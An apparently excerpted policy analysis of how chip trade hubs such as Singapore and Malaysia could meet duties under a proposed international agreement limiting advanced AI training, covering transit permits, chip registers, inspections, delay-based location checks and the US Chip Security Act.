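Under both the American chip controls and the sanctions on Russia, hubs are asked to enforce rules that other countries wrote. Under a restraint agreement, the hubs would be parties themselves, and researchers have drafted versions of what they might have to sign. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with commentary, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers superhuman AI a likely cause of human extinction. In this plan, the United States and China lead a coalition that bans the largest training runs and tracks AI chips to check that the ban holds. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposes a worldwide moratorium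 on dangerous AI development and takes principles from the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the newer text as one example of such an agreement and acknowledges that the political will to adopt it doesn't yet exist.

### What the MIRI draft asks of states without chip factories

The draft has no separate category for hubs. Malaysia would take on the same duties as any other party, including these:

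- gather every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared sites within 120 days, and send in a register of the chips, with serial numbers where available;
- update the register at least every 90 days;
- give 14 days' notice before anyone transfers AI chips, even inside the country, and wait for the coalition's technical body to approve;
- let inspectors into data centres and transport hubs, and show them records;
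- open a suspected site within 24 hours when the coalition's council calls a challenge inspection, meaning one that another party has requested; and
- acknowledge another party's concern within 36 hours and answer it within five days.

In return, sales of chips between parties would have a presumption of approval, while sales to outsiders would have a presumption of denial.

The 16-chip limit is so low that three full eight-chip servers exceed it, whereas the November 2026 US rule on remote access starts at 95 chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with 10,000 H100s, but expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A reseller in Singapore might keep a cluster that small in a rented storeroom.

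The draft also doesn't cover a hub's main business. It requires the sending and receiving parties in an international transfer to agree the route and the handover with the technical body, but the article doesn't mention a state whose airport the servers only pass through, or a state whose company arranged the sale from an office. Singapore is often in one of these two positions.

### Transit duties in two older treaties

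The UN's Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 applies to conventional weapons from battle tanks to small arms, and it defines trade to include transit, transshipment and brokering as well as exports and imports. But its duty on transit is weak. *Article 9* (2021), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press commentary, quotes the requirement that parties take "appropriate measures to regulate, where necessary and feasible", the transit of arms through their territory. A busy port could argue that opening containers wasn't feasible.

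The Chemical Weapons Convention has no article on goods in transit. It forbids parties to transfer chemical weapons to anyone, directly or indirectly, so a hub has no lawful trade in them to protect. Some of the most dangerous chemicals have small legitimate uses, such as medical research. For these, the convention's Verification Annex requires both the sending and the receiving state to notify the inspectorate at least 30 days before a transfer, and it forbids the receiving state to pass the chemical on to a third country.

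AI chips need a rule somewhere between these two. A complete ban on re-exporting chips would end much of the server trade in Singapore and Malaysia, but double notification would suit chips well. If the seller declares 100 servers and the buyer's government has heard of only 60, officials can ask about the other 40 before the plane leaves. Researchers now look for such gaps in customs statistics long after the goods have gone.

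### Seven duties for hubs

| Duty | Failure it answers | Cost to trade | How others would detect a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A domestic offence of diversion | A Singapore trader who sends chips on without lying has probably committed no crime there | Record-keeping, mainly for resellers | Chips go missing and nobody investigates |
| Permits for transit, including free zones | Short stays in Singapore's free trade zones need no permit, even for listed goods | Notice before each shipment | Airline cargo records match no permit |
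| A register by serial number | Malaysia has no count of the chips it has imported | An entry for every sale and move | Spot checks of racks against the register |
| Consent before re-export | The supplier's records end at the first foreign port | Waiting time, and fewer possible buyers | A chip turns up at an unlisted address |
| Inspection access | Visits need the host's consent, and companies often get warning | Staff time and some loss of privacy | Refusals and delays |
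| Customer checks for remote computing | Malaysia doesn't require data centres to disclose their end users | Slower sign-up for large customers | Access logs don't match the customer list |
| Deadlines for sharing evidence | Singapore waited more than a year for information about Supermicro | Legal staff, and some risk to open investigations | A shared log of overdue requests |

The offence would apply to anyone who moves a registered chip or transfers it to someone else without authorisation. In the Megaspeed case, Singapore's police had to prove where the servers ended up. Under this offence, they would only have to show that the servers had left their declared site and that the suspect had knowingly arranged it. Courts should be able to base fines on the value of the chips, since Malaysia's maximum fine for a company is about the price of 25 servers.

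Transit permits would cost traders little. A consignment of 100 servers with eight H100s each is worth about $20 million at $25,000 per chip. If the buyer had borrowed the whole sum at 8% a year, a 14-day wait would cost about $61,000 in interest, or 0.3% of the value. The buyer could avoid this cost by giving notice while the factory was still building the servers. Traders in second-hand machines would lose more, because they often sell at short notice.

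A register needs to cover every chip, or smugglers will use the gap. Under the MIRI draft, a dealer could sell 100 servers in pairs to 50 companies, and none of the buyers would have a cluster large enough to register. The technical body would have to approve each sale, but nobody would have to report afterwards where the servers were. Scher and colleagues considered registering every chip and decided against it, partly because they expect few loose chips to remain once the larger clusters are registered. That expectation looks optimistic for a hub, because selling small batches through shell companies is one of the two smuggling routes CNAS describes.

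Inspectors could rely on random samples. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 servers on the register and 50 of them are missing. An inspector who picks 60 entries at random and checks for those machines has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The inspector has to choose the entries on the day of the visit, because a manager who knew them in advance could borrow servers from a nearby data centre.

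An agreement that requires consent before re-export would need to specify whose consent a trader needs. If Washington alone decides, the requirement amounts to a US export licence, which hubs have already declined to enforce. The MIRI draft gives the decision to the technical body, although the United States and China could each veto it. A hub would also want a time limit on the decision, because otherwise the technical body could block a sale by not answering.

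Customer checks have to work across companies, because a customer could rent 300 chips from each of three providers and seem small to each of them. Each provider would therefore have to identify the customer's ultimate parent and report large rentals to one office that could add them up. Scher and colleagues rely more on monitoring what the chips compute, which is the right test for a limit on training, but inspectors could use customer records to decide which machines to look at first.

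The last duty is the one suppliers are most likely to resist. The five-day deadline in the MIRI draft applies to every party, including the United States, and is half the ten days the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If it had applied when Singapore first asked about Supermicro on 7 July 2025, Washington would have had to answer by 12 July. But a bare clarification wouldn't have helped Singapore's prosecutors much, so the duty would have to explicitly cover sales records and serial numbers and allow perhaps two months for certified copies. A supplier state could withhold something to protect its own investigation, but it should have to give a reason and a date for reconsidering.

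### How a location check works

Between inspections, software could test a chip's location every hour. One method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

1. A trusted server at a known address sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip uses a secret key stored inside it to turn the number into a digital signature, and sends this back.
3. The server stops the clock. It checks the signature with the chip's public key, which the register lists beside the serial number, to confirm that the reply came from that chip.
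4. The server converts the round-trip time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The random number stops an owner from replaying an old reply. The last step uses this formula:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 kilometres between the server and the chip. A smuggler might have a faster connection, such as a chain of microwave towers, so a cautious estimate would use the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 kilometres per millisecond, which raises the limit to 150 kilometres.

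| Round trip from a Singapore server | Maximum distance by fibre | Absolute maximum | Could the chip be in Shenzhen? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | 150 km | No |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | No |
| 20 milliseconds | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Only with a link faster than fibre |
| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | Yes |

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A reply from a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre and 17.3 milliseconds at the speed of light. A genuine reply within 17 milliseconds therefore proves that the chip is not in Shenzhen, even if the owner has disguised its network address.

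Johor is much harder to separate from Singapore. Its capital, Johor Bahru, is only about 25 kilometres from central Singapore, so the fastest possible reply by fibre takes a quarter of a millisecond, before delays from network equipment and the signature itself. A one-millisecond reply would put the chip within 150 kilometres, an area that includes Singapore, southern Johor and the Indonesian island of Batam. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that campaigns for these checks, gives their precision as about 50 miles, or 80 kilometres. This is enough to show that a chip hasn't gone to China, but someone would still have to visit to confirm which side of the Malaysian border it is on.

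A chip's owner can delay its reply but can't make it arrive early. A 30-millisecond reply could come from Shenzhen or from a congested network in Johor, so the rules would have to require the owner to fix the connection or accept an inspection. A smuggler with a chip in Shenzhen couldn't get around the check with a relay computer in Johor, because the relay would still have to wait for the chip's signature. But a smuggler who stole the chip's key could put it in a cheap computer in Johor that answered in the chip's place.

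Researchers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey 2026), a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. That doesn't show the checks would survive an attack by a government. Scher and colleagues expect chip mechanisms that could withstand competent state opponents to take two to five years to develop, and point out that owners of existing chips could refuse to update the software.

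A location check also does not show who is using the chip, because a chip in Johor replies just as quickly when a customer in Hangzhou is training a model on it.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own tool

The United States may soon require some form of location check without waiting for an agreement. Eight members of the House of Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that location checks are appealing because the Bureau of Industry and Security has too few resources to follow smugglers itself.

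*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Commerce could choose the mechanism, and *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists the options as signals from the chip, inspections or statements by the company. The law could therefore require hourly location data or little more than a letter from the owner. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, rightly notes that the inspection option calls for "periodic" audits, which owners might be able to predict.

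The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, recalls the company's private reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", though it never put this in writing. Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account. Six companies that track sensitive shipments support the bill, according to an NBC News report in Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*, but they might also gain business from it.

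In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill. China objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His approval was the last they needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congress had not passed the defence bill by 5 December, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law in some form.

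In December 2025, Nvidia announced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, for customers to monitor their chips across several data centres, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Parameter, a financial news site, describes it as voluntary software that runs on the customer's machines and turns network data into map coordinates. An honest company could use it to find a missing rack, but a smuggler can leave it off or route the connection through Johor so that the network address looks right. A delay check is harder to fool because it relies on travel time, not the address.

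### One consignment of 100 servers

Suppose a Taiwanese factory sells 100 servers, each with eight H100s, to a cloud company in Singapore that will install them in Johor. Taiwan might not be able to sign the agreement, but Scher and colleagues suggest it could accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear sites.

| Day | What happens | What goes on record |
| --- | --- | --- |
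| 20 days before the flight | The factory finishes the servers | 800 serial numbers and public keys, the buyer and its parent company |
| 14 days before | Seller and buyer each notify the technical body | The route, the carrier and the address in Johor, with copies to Singapore and Malaysia |
| Day 0 | The cargo spends a night in a Singapore free trade zone | A transit permit and a count of sealed pallets |
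| Day 1 | Trucks take the pallets to Johor | Malaysian customs match the seals to the same permit |
| Day 6 | Technicians switch on the servers | The first location replies and an inspector's count |
| Day 10 | The company starts renting them out | Each large customer and its parent company |

On day 60 the owner secretly sends 40 of the servers, containing 320 chips, to an undeclared building in Shenzhen. This breaches the agreement because the chips are now somewhere no inspector knows about. If China had joined the agreement, the same shipment could have been lawful with approval.

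Suppose 320 of the 800 chips at a Malaysian site are moved to Shenzhen. If the owner connects them to the checking server, their replies will take at least 17 milliseconds. If not, they won't reply at all. A few missing replies mean little, because with 1% of the machines off for repair, eight of the 800 chips wouldn't answer on an ordinary day. Losing 320 at once would justify a visit the next morning, and the inspector would find 40 empty spaces where the machines had been. Malaysian prosecutors would then have most of what they needed for a diversion charge, even if they never learned about Shenzhen, though they would still have to prove who had arranged the move.

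Missing chips would need to be detected quickly. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to do the amount of computing at which their draft agreement bans a training run, so 320 would take about five weeks. A register that the owner updated every 90 days might not reveal the loss until the run was nearly finished. An hourly location check would leave the parties about a month to act.

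An owner could divert chips slowly by taking one server a month and reporting it as broken. The MIRI draft addresses this well by keeping a broken chip on the register until officials have watched someone destroy it. The owner would have to produce either the chip or a certificate of its destruction.

The owner could also leave all 100 servers in Johor and rent them to a single customer for a banned training run. All 800 chips would pass every location check. The run would take about two weeks, so a monthly report on customers could arrive after it had finished. An agreement would need to require the operator to report a rental of this size before it began, and inspectors would need some way to see what the chips were computing.

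### Why a hub would join

The most obvious benefit to a hub is reliable access to chips. A hub would accept conditions in exchange for supply, as the Emirates did, but the terms would be public and the same for every party. That would matter a good deal in Malaysia, where lenders have been wary of data centres since the American rule of November 2026. A presumption of approval would still not guarantee supply. The coalition's council could also cap total chip production, so a hub would want to know in advance how the parties would divide a smaller supply.

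The Chip Security Act offers hubs less. The 2025 text in Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* includes a statement that the United States can foster goodwill by providing allies and partners with advanced computing. The statement is in an opening "sense of Congress", which expresses an opinion and gives a hub no right to any chips.

A hub would also want a say in the rules, but the MIRI draft offers little. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, which can invite other parties to take part in debates and can amend the agreement by themselves. The draft leaves room for states with "specific leverage over AI development" to join the council. Hubs have some leverage, since the parties couldn't track chips without them. A reasonable compromise would give hubs one rotating seat, with a full vote on transit and inspection rules.

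The draft's financial terms are more generous. Council members would pay for the central budget, so a hub would pay only for its own customs officers, police and regulators. A rich hub such as Singapore could easily afford these. Other hubs might need funding as well as training and equipment.

Equal duties on rival hubs may matter most, because a hub that enforced the rules alone would lose trade to its neighbours. Some routes for Russian goods appear to have moved in this way. It would be safer to start the transit duties on a fixed date, and deny new chips to any hub that missed it, than to wait until Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and the Emirates had all passed the necessary laws. Waiting would let any one of them hold up the rest. The treaty banning nuclear tests requires 44 named states to ratify it, and it has not entered into force since states adopted it in 1996.

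### Objections from the hubs

Hubs could reasonably object that the MIRI draft treats the parties unequally. A challenge inspection needs the agreement of every council member, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on their own territory, but Singapore could not. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Singapore, Malaysia and the Emirates have all joined that convention, so they have already accepted short-notice foreign inspections in principle. Copying the convention's voting rule would answer much of the objection, if Washington and Beijing would accept it. Even then, states might rarely use the right, since none requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

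Two other parts of the draft would worry a small country. A party that left would have to give a year's notice and then hand over or disable every large cluster. For Malaysia, this could mean giving up data centres worth tens of billions of dollars. The draft also allows parties to sabotage or attack facilities as a last resort when there is credible evidence of banned work, and argues that the threat deters cheating. A hub that had itself reported missing chips and was helping to find them could fairly ask for protection from such action, because otherwise it would have a reason to keep quiet.

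Keeping customer information secret is a harder problem. Data centres in Singapore and Johor hold the records of banks, governments and companies that compete with each other. Under the draft, the technical body would pass everything it received to both the United States and China. Some customers would leave if their names went to either government. The draft allows for less physical access at sensitive sites and requires inspectors to report only what is relevant, but neither measure covers customer lists that the operator has already handed over.

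The hub's regulator could keep the customers' names and send the technical body only serial numbers, locations and the size of each rental. It would release a name when a rental passed the threshold or a chip went missing. This would protect most customers' privacy, but Washington and Beijing would have to trust the regulator. They might reasonably refuse to trust one in the Emirates, where the national security adviser controls the largest AI company.

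The administrative burden is the easiest objection to answer, at least for large data centres. The draft calls for continuous verification at declared sites, which at first would probably mean inspectors on the premises. Keeping one inspector at a site around the clock takes about five people, so covering all 117 of Malaysia's approved data centre projects, if developers built them all, would take about 585 inspectors. At an assumed $100,000 each, they would cost about $59 million a year, or 0.2% of the data centre and cloud investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. Recruiting and training them could take years, so the first inspections would have to focus on the largest sites.

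Small traders would find compliance harder than large traders would. A company that sells ten servers a year would need to file the same notices as one that sells 10,000, and some small traders would give up the business. Hubs could reduce the burden with a single online form and free help with classifying chips. Exempting small traders would be a mistake, because smugglers would then split their orders to qualify.
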